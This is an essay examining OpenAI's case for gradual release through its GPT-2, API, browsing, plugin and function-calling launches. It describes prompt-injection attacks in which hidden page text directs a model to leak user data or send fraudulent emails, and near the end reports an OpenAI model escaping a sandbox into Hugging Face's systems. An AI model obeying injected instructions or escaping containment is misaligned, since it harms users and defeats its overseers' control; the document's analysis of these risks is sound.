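# OpenAI's case for gradual release, tested on its browsing, plugin and agent launches

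## What OpenAI launched in 2023 and how it had released models before

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, uses the term "iterative deployment" for its practice of releasing successive AI systems gradually, so that it can learn from how people use them and society has time to adjust. The company cited this practice on March 23, 2023, when it began connecting ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services. By then it had four years of experience with cautious releases, starting with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. It has since given more than one account of what it learned from those releases.

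### ChatGPT before and after tools

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word. Given a question, it produces a likely answer word by word. In early 2023 that was nearly all ChatGPT did. In its launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), OpenAI wrote that the only thing such models can do "out-of-the-box is emit text", and that they can learn only from their training data. A model could write instructions for booking a table, but a person or another program had to follow them. The training data also stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI warned on a help page for the early ChatGPT that it had no internet connection and knew little about events after 2021.

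A tool is any outside function that a model can call, such as a browser, a code runner or a company's service. The software around the model adds a description of the available tools to the conversation. To use one, the model writes a text request in an agreed format. The software then runs the request and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read.

In 2023, a ChatGPT plugin was an add-on that let the model call a third party's service or one of OpenAI's own tools. To make one, a company needed an API (application programming interface, a set of commands through which one program uses another) and a short "manifest" file describing what the plugin did and how to call it. Users chose which plugins to turn on, and the model determined when to use them. Twelve companies had plugins ready at launch, including Expedia for travel, OpenTable for restaurants and Instacart for groceries.

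OpenAI ran two more plugins itself. The web browser, later called Browse with Bing, found pages through Microsoft's Bing search, read them as text and cited them in its answers. It could not fill in or submit forms. The code interpreter ran Python code written by the model in a closed environment without internet access, and users could upload files for it to analyze or convert. OpenAI also published code for a "retrieval" plugin that organizations could use to let ChatGPT search their own documents. Only the third-party plugins were meant to do things in the outside world, such as booking a flight or ordering food.

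An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human direction between the steps. The ChatGPT of March 2023 was at most a limited agent, since it might call a plugin or two before answering the user.

Tools also brought a new weakness, called prompt injection. The model reads both web pages and the user's request as text, and it can confuse the two. If someone hides a line in a page telling the model to send them the user's data, the model may follow it. OpenAI's red-teamers, the people it asks to attack its products before release, found that plugins without safeguards could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection" and send fraudulent emails.

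Plugins began in alpha, when only a small invited group has access. In a beta, subscribers can opt in, and at general availability everyone on the eligible plans gets the product. Moving through these stages is staged release, which means making one system available in steps, to more people or with more functions each time. Iterative deployment is a wider idea that covers a series of systems and depends on applying lessons from one system to the next, though a company can do either without the other.

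### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size). It could write a page or more of coherent prose on many subjects. AI researchers usually shared their trained models at the time, but OpenAI withheld this one because, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing. It published only a version with 124 million parameters. OpenAI called this an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and conceded that some other researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped the delay would allow time for a discussion.

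Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought GPT-2 was nothing special, and some thought OpenAI was withholding it to get into the news. OpenAI had probably made the reaction worse by giving selected news outlets a demo, which Nolan (2025) recalled in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*.

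When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it gave no schedule for releasing the larger versions but promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began using the term "staged release" in May, in what MIT Technology Review called a revision of the company's stance. That month it published a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with outside partners. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, explained that the gaps between releases left time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

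OpenAI and its partners used the time for research. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. Programs for detecting machine-written text reached an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. In its August update, OpenAI wrote that the persuasion results had made it more cautious. It still planned to release the full model within months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. This is close to a stop condition, which states in advance what finding would make a company halt, but OpenAI didn't specify how much misuse would be enough.

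OpenAI kept to its plan. By November the Cornell team had found that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous size, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while admitting that it could not know of every threat. Although other developers had published larger models in the meantime, OpenAI completed the staged release to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

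So the last stage was more a trial of the procedure than a decision about a uniquely dangerous model, and we can't tell from the episode whether the delay prevented any harm. The method is also limited because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so each step was final. Even keeping a model on one's own servers may fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights (the file of learned parameters) leaked 12 days after its makers first offered it as a hosted service.

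### The API

OpenAI changed its release method with its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020 customers could send text to the model through an API and get text back, while the model stayed on OpenAI's machines. This let the company widen access by adding users and also take access away. OpenAI launched the API as a "private beta rather than general availability" (OpenAI, 2020) because it could not foresee all the consequences. Before a customer's application could go live, it had to pass a review of how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer would handle misuse.

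OpenAI gave three reasons for offering the model through an API instead of publishing it. The first was that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that models this large were too expensive for most organizations to run themselves. The third was safety, since OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access. From then on, the release process that was supposed to produce safety lessons also earned OpenAI revenue.

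### WebGPT, the forerunner of browsing

The 2023 browser had a research precursor in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions by looking things up. The model used a text-only browser, with commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase or quote a passage. At each step it saw a written summary of where it was and issued one command. When it had collected enough quotations, it wrote an answer with references.

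The training started with about 6,000 examples of people doing the same task in the same browser, which the model learned to imitate. People then compared around 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and the researchers used most of these judgments to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the second model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on the forum Reddit 69% of the time. On a set of questions designed to trip people up, 75% of its answers were true, better than plain GPT-3 but short of human performance. It sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. Nakano and colleagues also worried that citations would make wrong answers look authoritative.

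The WebGPT paper discusses the risks of giving a model live web access. If a model could submit forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and training might then reward this behavior. WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, so OpenAI's researchers judged the risk very low. But they argued that the "burden of proof of safety" for connecting a model to the web should rise with the model's capabilities, including during training. When OpenAI added browsing to ChatGPT 15 months after the paper, it kept much the same restriction on what the model could do online.

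### The 2022 procedure and the launch of ChatGPT

In March 2022 OpenAI set down how it released models, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The procedure has five parts:

1. Analyze the risks before release, using safety tests and red-teaming.
2. Start with a small group of users. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and so did InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions.
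3. Pilot new kinds of use and study the results. OpenAI had tried out the writing of long texts with a few customers, for example.
4. Keep watch on usage, by reviewing what customers build and capping how much and how fast they can use the model.
5. Review safety incidents and major releases in detail afterwards.

The idea was to learn as much as possible from small releases before making larger ones. By then, OpenAI had ended the API's waitlist because it had gained confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. It said the advice applied mainly to companies offering models through an API.

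ChatGPT, launched eight months later, did not fit this procedure well, because OpenAI opened it to the public without trying it on a small group first. It was released free of charge as a "research preview" on November 30, 2022. OpenAI (2022) called it "the latest step" in its iterative deployment, which is fair in the wider sense, because ChatGPT was a close relative of InstructGPT and OpenAI credited the lessons of GPT-3 and its code-writing model Codex for some of the safety measures. According to a press account that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, many employees did not notice the launch, including some who worked on safety. The highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, but ChatGPT reached a million within five days.

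### How OpenAI later told the GPT-2 story

*How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, presents the company's handling of GPT-2 as the opposite of iterative deployment. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental task as well as a person, to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practice by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. By 2025 it instead expected a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which would teach it how to make the next one safe.

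Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected. He is listed as first author on both the May 2019 update and the 2022 procedure. Nolan reported that Brundage said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one, and Brundage said that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden AGI.

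OpenAI's chief executive gave a third version in April 2026. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the fear of releasing GPT-2 was "a misplaced worry", but that it had led the company to discover iterative deployment, which he called "one of the most important things we've figured out".

The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the motive. OpenAI wrote then about fake news, impersonation and spam, and its announcement did not cite a sudden leap to AGI as a reason. The idea that the release was practice also has some support, because the company called its decision an experiment and hoped the finished release would help developers of "future powerful models".

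It is harder to tell whether the worry was misplaced. OpenAI found no misuse in 2019, which is some evidence for Altman's view. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement and now works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, later compared the decision to financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison (2024) discusses Clark's essay in *GPT-2 five years later*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when a technology improves exponentially, people who refuse to risk acting too early will act too late.

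Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought the 2025 account implied that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern, and should otherwise keep shipping. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues had instead put the burden on showing that a model was safe, and wanted that burden to grow as models improved. In his 2026 text, Altman promises "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in, which fairly describes what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

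## The argument for gradual release in the 2023 announcements

When OpenAI launched plugins in March 2023, it explained the gradual release in a single sentence, citing its "iterative deployment philosophy" and its wish to study the plugins' "real-world use, impact, and safety and alignment challenges". (Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people intend.) It wrote more about the philosophy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023), a February essay in which Sam Altman described how the company meant to approach AGI, and in *Our approach to AI safety* (OpenAI, 2023), published on April 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amid 'hallucinations,' OpenAI details how it's striving to improve the accuracy* (2023), the company published the April text hours after President Joe Biden called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products.

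The complete argument isn't in any one of these texts. Put together from all three, it has four premises:

1. Tests before release can't show a developer everything that people will do with a system.
2. Mistakes made with today's systems do little damage, and the developer can put them right.
3. What the developer learns from one system helps to make the next one safe.
4. A gradual transition to powerful AI is better for society than a sudden one.

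OpenAI concluded that it should release increasingly powerful systems as it built them, and widen access to each one step by step.

| Premise | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Plugins announcement | *Our approach to AI safety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests miss things | Yes: practice turns out "more strangely than expected" | Implied by the wish to study real-world use | Yes: there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab" |
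| Early mistakes are small and fixable | Yes: the stakes are "relatively low" | No, but OpenAI describes limits on what plugins can do | In part: OpenAI can watch for misuse and act on it |
| Lessons carry over | Yes: OpenAI learns from "less powerful versions" | Mainly for plugins themselves, with wider access "as we learn more" | Yes: real-world use is critical to making systems safer over time |
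| Gradual is better than sudden | Yes | No | Yes: society "must have time to update and adjust" |

The premise about testing has the best support. In an April 2023 TED talk, *The inside story of ChatGPT's astonishing potential*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled that people had mainly abused GPT-3 to write Viagra spam, though the company had feared they would use it to spread misinformation and tip elections (Brockman, 2023). OpenAI had already reported in 2022 that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". Brockman's other example was GPT-4, which OpenAI showed to the online school Khan Academy before release. The school noticed that the model went along with students' mistakes in math. The school's founder, Sal Khan, spent 20 hours of his own time correcting the model, and OpenAI needed a couple of months to train the fault away.

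But OpenAI's tests before release had already found dangers in plugins. Besides prompt injection and fraudulent emails, the red-teamers found ways to get around safety restrictions and to misuse information that users sent to a plugin. OpenAI wrote that it was using these findings to design safeguards and also "to inform our decision to gradually deploy access". So it went slowly partly because of dangers it already knew about, not just because of the limits of laboratory testing. A developer has to let some people try a product to find the dangers it can't foresee, but it can fix a known danger and test again before anyone outside uses the product. OpenAI wrote that it had put several safeguards in place, but it didn't report how well they held up against the same attacks.

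There is less evidence that early mistakes do little harm. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in the week of GPT-4's release, "We want to make our mistakes while the stakes are low" (The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). This is a judgment about the models of that time, and the February essay makes much the same judgment without any data. The April post does explain how OpenAI could recover from a mistake. As with GPT-3's API, the company controls access and can stop misuse. That works well when the harm comes from a series of bad replies, but it can't undo an email that a plugin has already sent.

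In February, OpenAI had argued at length that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. The plugins announcement doesn't mention this need for time. It cites a recent OpenAI working paper, which found that language models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them, and offers to study those effects with outside researchers and customers.

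OpenAI appealed to demand for plugins, writing that users had been asking for them since ChatGPT came out and that many developers were experimenting with similar ideas. These are ordinary reasons to launch a product and have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI made a more general point in its February essay, where it said it expected more use of AI to do mostly good and wanted to promote it. The argument for gradual release needs some claim like this, because if releasing a system brought no benefit, the easiest way to avoid mistakes with it would be to keep it in the laboratory.

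### From the premises to the conclusion

The four premises make a good case against one particular plan, building AGI in secret and releasing it all at once. OpenAI's leaders usually compared their approach with that plan. At TED, Brockman described a developer that builds something very powerful in private, works out the safety, pushes "go" and hopes. He found this terrifying and said he didn't know how anyone would do it. In an interview earlier that spring, published in Axios' *Checking in with Open AI* (2023), he contrasted developing technology "without any contact with reality" with a "much more continuous, smooth path".

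The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Alexander, 2023) that the argument, read literally, implies a much slower pace than OpenAI's. A company that believed the argument would release one system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. In his view, OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it didn't do years of secret research and then publish everything at once. The premises seem to require some pause between releases, since the developer needs time to apply the lessons and the public needs time to adjust.

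Brockman argued against waiting, though in answer to a different question. Computers get faster and algorithms get better whether or not anyone combines them into a large model. If developers hold back, the unused potential builds up into what he called an "overhang", and the first group to use it makes a bigger jump, to a very powerful system that nobody has had time to adjust to. Alexander had reconstructed a similar argument on OpenAI's behalf, but he doubted it. The strategy gives up time now to gain time later, which helps only if the companies involved become careful at the right moment and governments respond sensibly. The overhang argument also supports building a system more strongly than it supports offering it to millions of people, since a developer could build it and show it to researchers and officials first.

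The premises also conflict on how many people should get access. Having more users helps the company discover unexpected uses, and Brockman told Axios that OpenAI had cut its prices by about 70% in 2022 and roughly tenfold in 2023, partly because "we need feedback". But limiting the number of users keeps mistakes small. A staged release is a compromise, and the plugins launch, with its waitlist and small first group, was a reasonable one as designed. How well a staged release works depends on whether the company widens access because of what it has learned or simply because time has passed.

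### Soares's comments on the draft

Before publishing *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards AGI as a likely cause of human extinction. Soares (2023) later set the draft wording, his comments and the final wording side by side in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, so readers can see what the criticism changed.

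Soares mainly objected to the inference that gradual release leads to a gradual transition. He expects AI abilities to change sharply at some point, and he didn't think releasing weaker systems beforehand would make that change more gradual. OpenAI kept its sentence about gradual and sudden transitions unchanged. This doesn't address his objection, because someone can agree that a gradual transition would be better and still doubt that releasing chatbots will bring one about.

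OpenAI did soften a related claim. The draft said that deploying less powerful systems would "avoid" a "one shot to get it right" scenario, in which the first attempt has to succeed because a failure would be final. Soares replied that it wouldn't help with the problems of this kind that he foresaw, and that the reasoning looked to him like a rationalization for continuing the "fun/cool work" of making AI more capable. In the published essay, OpenAI changed "avoid" to "minimize", which allows that some of these situations will remain, though for Soares a single one would be enough to cause a disaster.

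The draft said one benefit of a gradual transition was that OpenAI could learn as much as possible from its deployments. Soares noted that there are other ways to learn about a system, such as studying its internal workings, and the published essay omitted the clause. But OpenAI still promised in the essay to "continuously learn and adapt" through deployment, and its April post called learning from real-world use "a critical component" of safety.

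OpenAI made a more substantial change to what it said about the balance between safety and capability. In the draft, OpenAI argued that progress on the two often has to happen together. Soares agreed that they were connected, but he thought capability was far ahead and that researchers could do years of safety work if capability work paused. OpenAI added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. It didn't explain how to measure the ratio, and Soares had warned that even a slightly better ratio would end in catastrophe. He also asked OpenAI to be clearer about when it would change its plans, and it added three words, "around continuous deployment".

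Soares concluded that Altman had reworded some sentences so that people with different expectations could accept them, without engaging much with the large disagreements. He partly blamed himself for having been too polite, and published blunter versions of his comments. He had also praised several passages, including the promise to operate as if the risks of AGI were existential. His case also has a gap, because he pointed out that some people expect the sharp change but said he wasn't trying to argue that it would happen.

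The two sides partly agreed on this. OpenAI wrote in the same essay that the transition would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages", even if it started slowly, and Soares marked that passage with a "+1". If the final stages are fast, a developer will have the least time to learn from each system when the systems are most dangerous.

### When a lesson carries over

Fixing a fault in a weak system helps with a stronger one only if the stronger system has the same kind of fault and the fix doesn't depend on the model being weak. The developer also has to notice when the fix stops working, before the failure does serious harm. Experience with weak systems won't reveal faults that appear only in strong ones.

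Factual errors fit OpenAI's argument well, because both GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, made things up, and people could often tell. In its April post, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, and that a main source of data for the improvement was ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong. We can't tell from the figure how much of the gain came from this feedback, because GPT-4 was also a more capable model. Still, this is the most concrete example in the three texts of how people's use of one system helped improve the next.

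Supervision is harder to carry over. OpenAI trained its models partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Brockman said at TED that anyone can see when an answer to a math problem is wrong, but that you have to read a book to judge a summary of it. He thought OpenAI would need better ways of supervising models as their tasks got harder. Altman told Fridman that OpenAI had a technique that "works for our current scale", but he did not think anyone had yet discovered how to align "a super powerful system" (The Singju Post). The February essay likewise calls for new alignment techniques, and for tests that show when the current ones are failing.

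In 2023, OpenAI didn't expect its existing methods to keep working unchanged. The more plausible claim is that experience with earlier releases helps with later ones. A company that has dealt with spam, false answers and angry users has built monitoring systems and learned to respond quickly, and it can reuse those systems and skills even if each particular fix goes out of date.

The absence of a harm is the hardest thing to learn from. People may have left GPT-3 out of their election campaigns because they weren't interested, because OpenAI's checks stopped them, or because the model wasn't good enough. If the model wasn't good enough, the lack of misuse is no reassurance about GPT-4. Alexander wrote that someone studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about aligning modern AI. He offered this as part of an argument for going fast now and saving the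 extra time for later, more instructive systems. But it is in tension with OpenAI's premise, because the less early systems can teach, the less reason there is to release them in order to learn from them.

### Whether tools were a small step

OpenAI's argument is about a series of models, each somewhat more powerful than the last. Plugins were a different kind of step, since they let an existing kind of chatbot do new things.

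It can reasonably be called a small step. OpenAI's own browser and code interpreter weren't meant to act on the outside world, and the browser ran separately from the company's other systems. OpenAI said third-party plugins would take "safe, constrained actions" at the user's explicit request. In Brockman's demonstration at TED, ChatGPT drew a picture of a meal, sent the ingredients to Instacart and drafted a tweet about it, but Brockman looked over the tweet and clicked "run" himself. As long as a person approves each action, a model with tools is not very different from one that writes suggestions.

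OpenAI also gave reasons to call it a large one. It warned of "significant new risks", including harmful or unintended actions, more capable fraudsters, and mistakes by the model "in new domains". When the head of TED, Chris Anderson, asked why something terrible might not suddenly emerge from these models, Brockman replied that connecting them to the world was "incredibly emergent", and that this was one reason to deploy incrementally. He had just explained that OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's coding performance from models a thousand or more times smaller. Nobody had a similar method for predicting what would happen when a model could send email.

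ChatGPT's first four months were also weak evidence about plugins, especially the ones that could order or send things. They showed how often the model was wrong or rude, but a person still had to act on its advice before it could affect anything outside the conversation, and attackers couldn't hijack it through web pages because it didn't read them. This supports a small trial of tools, because only a trial would show how the new attacks worked in practice. The read-only browser was a much smaller step than plugins that could take actions, but OpenAI used the same sentence to justify both.

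### The 2025 defense

*How we think about safety and alignment*, the March 2025 post that also retold the GPT-2 story, contains OpenAI's fullest answer to whether lessons carry over. OpenAI had once expected a sudden jump to AGI, which it called "discontinuous" progress. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, which it called "continuous" progress. "In the continuous world view, deployment aids rather than opposes safety," OpenAI wrote. It compared the launch of ChatGPT to a Rorschach inkblot test, because people who expected a jump thought the launch was bad for safety, while people who expected steady progress thought it was a chance to learn.

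OpenAI's leaders already thought this way in 2023. Altman told Fridman that he saw progress as a "continual exponential", and Brockman said at TED that technologies, even nuclear weapons, generally improve smoothly. Nuclear weapons are an awkward example, because in 1945 a single bomb could suddenly do what had taken a large fleet of bombers.

OpenAI's 2025 argument also infers safety from usefulness too quickly. A safeguard that works because the model can't write a convincing lie or find a hole in its own software environment will fail once the model can, even though the model may acquire that ability very gradually. OpenAI partly allowed for this. It cautioned in the same post that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems", and it planned to test dangerous behavior in secure settings as well as learn from public use. Continuity makes lessons more likely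 to carry over, but a developer still has to check whether each one does.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company makes small, frequent releases. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, because some of its new systems might differ greatly from the old ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, worried that gradual rollouts could expose the public to harmful capabilities before the company had dealt with them.

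Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for present systems, provided the developer takes proper precautions, but he doesn't accept its assumption that progress is smooth. He thinks OpenAI had already made several sudden advances, including GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. He worries most about a future change in which safety methods stop working just as models become capable enough to make the failure dangerous. He expects the two to happen together because the new capability would itself defeat the safeguards. If he is right, the premise about low-stakes mistakes and the premise about lessons fail at the same time.

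Some direct evidence of how quickly lessons go out of date appeared in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI's staff had written detailed instructions that year to teach its models the right way to do things at the company. Brockman said a number of these had become "net negative" for performance with Astra, the company's new model, because it found better ways of its own. He compared the instructions to training wheels. This failure was harmless and concerned performance rather than safety, but it shows that guidance for one model can hinder the next in less than a year.

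A more serious example from the same interview concerns sandboxing, which means running code in a closed environment. In 2023 OpenAI had called proper sandboxing its primary consideration for the code interpreter. Three years later Brockman had to explain how one of its models had escaped a sandbox during an internal run and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The interviewer blamed poor testing of the sandbox. Brockman replied that the model had done "very creative things" to get out, and that OpenAI had started work on a more secure design early in the year because it saw stronger models coming. OpenAI had retained the lesson from 2023 that a developer should isolate a model's code, but had to learn again how strong the isolation needed to be.

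## How access widened in 2023 and what was learned at each step

Gradual release works as a way of learning only if the company gives a product to a few people, watches what happens, fixes what goes wrong before letting more people in, and repeats this each time it widens access. OpenAI promised something like this for plugins in March 2023, when it said it planned to offer "larger-scale access as we learn more". Its release notes show when it widened access over the rest of that year, but they contain very little about what it had learned by each date.

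### A lesson from GPT-3

OpenAI had completed this loop before, and described it in a footnote to its 2022 post on misuse. It worried early on that people might use GPT-3 for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. People had written long misleading texts by hand for past operations, so OpenAI capped the length of the model's output. It then let a few customers generate longer texts in a pilot, and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. This led OpenAI to think that short messages, which can spread a misleading story or make it look popular, might be the greater danger.

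OpenAI described each step from its original fear to its revised belief, so readers can also see where the lesson is weak. OpenAI gave no figures, and it may not have learned much about propagandists from a few customers who had agreed to work with it.

The same post gives a second example of experience with one model improving the next. OpenAI at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project and didn't filter its training data as strictly as it might have. While running the API, it built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to detect hateful, violent or sexual output. It then used them to clean the training data for later models.

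By 2023 OpenAI had several ways to learn about plugins. It ran ChatGPT on its own servers, so it could study how people used plugins, and it already had red-team results. It invited outside researchers to apply for access to study plugin risks, and asked developers to contribute plugin tests to Evals, its public software for evaluating language models. The waitlist form asked people whether they would give feedback and which uses they had in mind, according to TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT Alpha*, a guide to the company's experimental features.

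OpenAI knew that this kind of monitoring had limits. It had caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3, but wrote in 2022 that measuring the social impact of models at the scale of its API was very hard, and that its internal studies "often raised more questions than answers". It was also vague about how its observations of plugins would affect what it did next. It planned to revise the technical rules for plugins, improve its safety systems, widen access for developers and ChatGPT users and, after the alpha, let API customers use plugins in their own products. It did not set a test that plugins had to pass before any of these steps.

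### The steps in the release notes

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give a date for each step. ChatGPT Plus, which appears in most of them, was the $20-a-month subscription.

| Date in 2023 | Days since the first release | What changed | Finding that OpenAI gave as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 23 | 0 | People on the waitlist began to get plugins, with 12 launch partners | Red-team results, as a reason to go slowly |
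| May 12 | 50 | Browsing and third-party plugins entered beta for all Plus subscribers | None |
| June 22 | 91 | Plus subscribers got browsing in the mobile app | None |
| July 6 | 105 | Code interpreter entered beta for all Plus subscribers | None |
| September 27 | 188 | Browsing returned for Plus subscribers | None in the note, but "useful feedback" in a post on X |
| October 17 | 208 | Browsing left beta | None |
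| November 6 | 228 | Plus and Enterprise customers could make custom GPTs | None in the note, but "insights from our plugins beta" in the announcement |

The biggest step for ChatGPT users came on May 12, when OpenAI let any subscriber turn on browsing and plugins in their settings. VentureBeat reported that there were more than 70 plugins by then, including ones for chess, recipes and live soccer. OpenAI invited subscribers to "enjoy early access to experimental new features". It still controlled who could build plugins, because it kept the waitlist for developers.

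The May note links to an article on OpenAI's rollout process. According to TestingCatalog's summary, OpenAI adjusts a feature after the alpha and moves it out of beta if it meets the company's quality standards. This follows the basic loop of gradual release, but the criteria in the summary cover performance, stability and user experience, and do not include safety.

OpenAI announced the beta in the same week that Google presented big upgrades to its rival chatbot, Bard. VentureBeat called this "a highly convenient moment". Competition may well have influenced the date, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Fifty days is also long enough for an alpha group to find many faults.

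In its July 6 note on code interpreter, OpenAI suggested using the tool to analyze data, make charts, edit files and do math. Its user studies before the March launch had already identified math and data analysis as good uses. By July OpenAI also had more than three months of experience isolating the code, but the note doesn't mention how well the isolation had worked. On August 28 OpenAI included the tool, by then called Advanced Data Analysis, in its new ChatGPT Enterprise plan with no limit on use.

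Browsing is the clearest example of the loop in 2023. OpenAI switched it off on July 3 because it sometimes displayed a web page's full text when a user asked for it. When OpenAI brought the feature back 86 days later, it wrote on X that it had received "useful feedback" since May (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols*, 2023). ChatGPT now identified itself to the sites it visited and followed robots.txt, a file that lists which pages on a site automated visitors should not access. Website owners could therefore decide what it was allowed to read, as Reuters' *ChatGPT users can now browse internet, OpenAI says* (2023) also reported. People outside the company could check the change, and The Decoder's *OpenAI lets ChatGPT loose on the internet again* noted that ChatGPT could no longer read the latest news from The New York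 Times.

It's less clear how much of the fix was new. In its March launch post, OpenAI describes the browser as set up to obey robots.txt and identify itself as "ChatGPT-User", but the company has edited the post since the launch and may have added that passage later. If the passage is original, OpenAI spent the summer getting the browser to do what it had promised in March. That would fit The Decoder's report that OpenAI described the chatbot as better at following sites' instructions, which suggests it had followed them to some extent before.

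OpenAI explained very little of this to the public. In *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose*, Lazzaro (2023) observed that the relaunch "didn't even warrant a blog post". Twenty days later, OpenAI moved browsing out of beta. In its October note, it told subscribers that they no longer needed to switch on a beta setting, and gave no results from the second trial.

### Function calling

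The widest release of tools that year was for developers, so it isn't in the ChatGPT notes. OpenAI announced it on June 13, 82 days after the plugin alpha began, in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). Developers could now give the models their own tools, such as a function that sends an email, and the developers' programs would carry out the model's requests. OpenAI had trained new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to recognize when a user's request called for a function.

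Plugins already connected the models to outside services, but only inside ChatGPT. Users needed a paid subscription and could choose from about 400 approved plugins, according to Latent Space's *Emergency Pod* (2023), an episode of a podcast for AI engineers. Function calling then let developers connect the models to any service they liked without OpenAI's approval.

In the announcement, OpenAI made its most direct statement in 2023 about what the plugin alpha had taught it when it wrote that "we have learned much about making tools and language models work together safely". It listed none of these lessons and instead described a problem it had not solved. Willison (2023) pointed out the same day that the problem was prompt injection, a term OpenAI didn't use. Someone had demonstrated the attack with text returned by a tool. OpenAI was working on the problem, and in the meantime it advised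 developers to take information only from tools they trusted and to ask the user to confirm before the program sent an email, posted online or bought something.

In June, OpenAI skipped a step in its gradual release process by expanding before it had solved a known problem. Red-teamers had found prompt injection before the March launch, and it was still an open research question when OpenAI widened access to developers whose tools it didn't review. OpenAI left those developers to add the safeguards.

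*OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection more strongly. It argues that function calling had none of the safeguards OpenAI had required for plugins, and that the models could now take a series of actions with no person involved. It also objects to the speed of the release, because OpenAI planned to move existing applications to the new models automatically on June 27.

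The complaint about safeguards is mostly right, since OpenAI only recommended confirmation steps. The complaint about June 27 is weaker. A model can't call a function until a developer has described one to it, so the update did not immediately turn existing chatbots into agents. Even by the critique's account, GPT-4 could already use tools to some extent without special training, and people had set it to work on various goals, some of them malicious. One limitation was that it often invented tools it did not have. So OpenAI could reasonably argue that developers were going to connect models to tools with or without its help, and that it was better to give them a reliable method along with a warning. But this argument doesn't depend on anything OpenAI learned from plugins.

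OpenAI did explain publicly how customer feedback changed its plans for the same release. It had intended to withdraw the older versions of its models in September 2023. On July 20, 37 days after announcing the release, it added a note to the announcement saying that, after reviewing customer feedback, it would keep them until at least June 2024. It acknowledged that a new version could be worse at some tasks even if it was better at most, and that its evaluation methods were imperfect. But the change concerned the reliability of customers' software, and OpenAI published nothing as specific about the safety of tools.

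### Limits on what the tools could do

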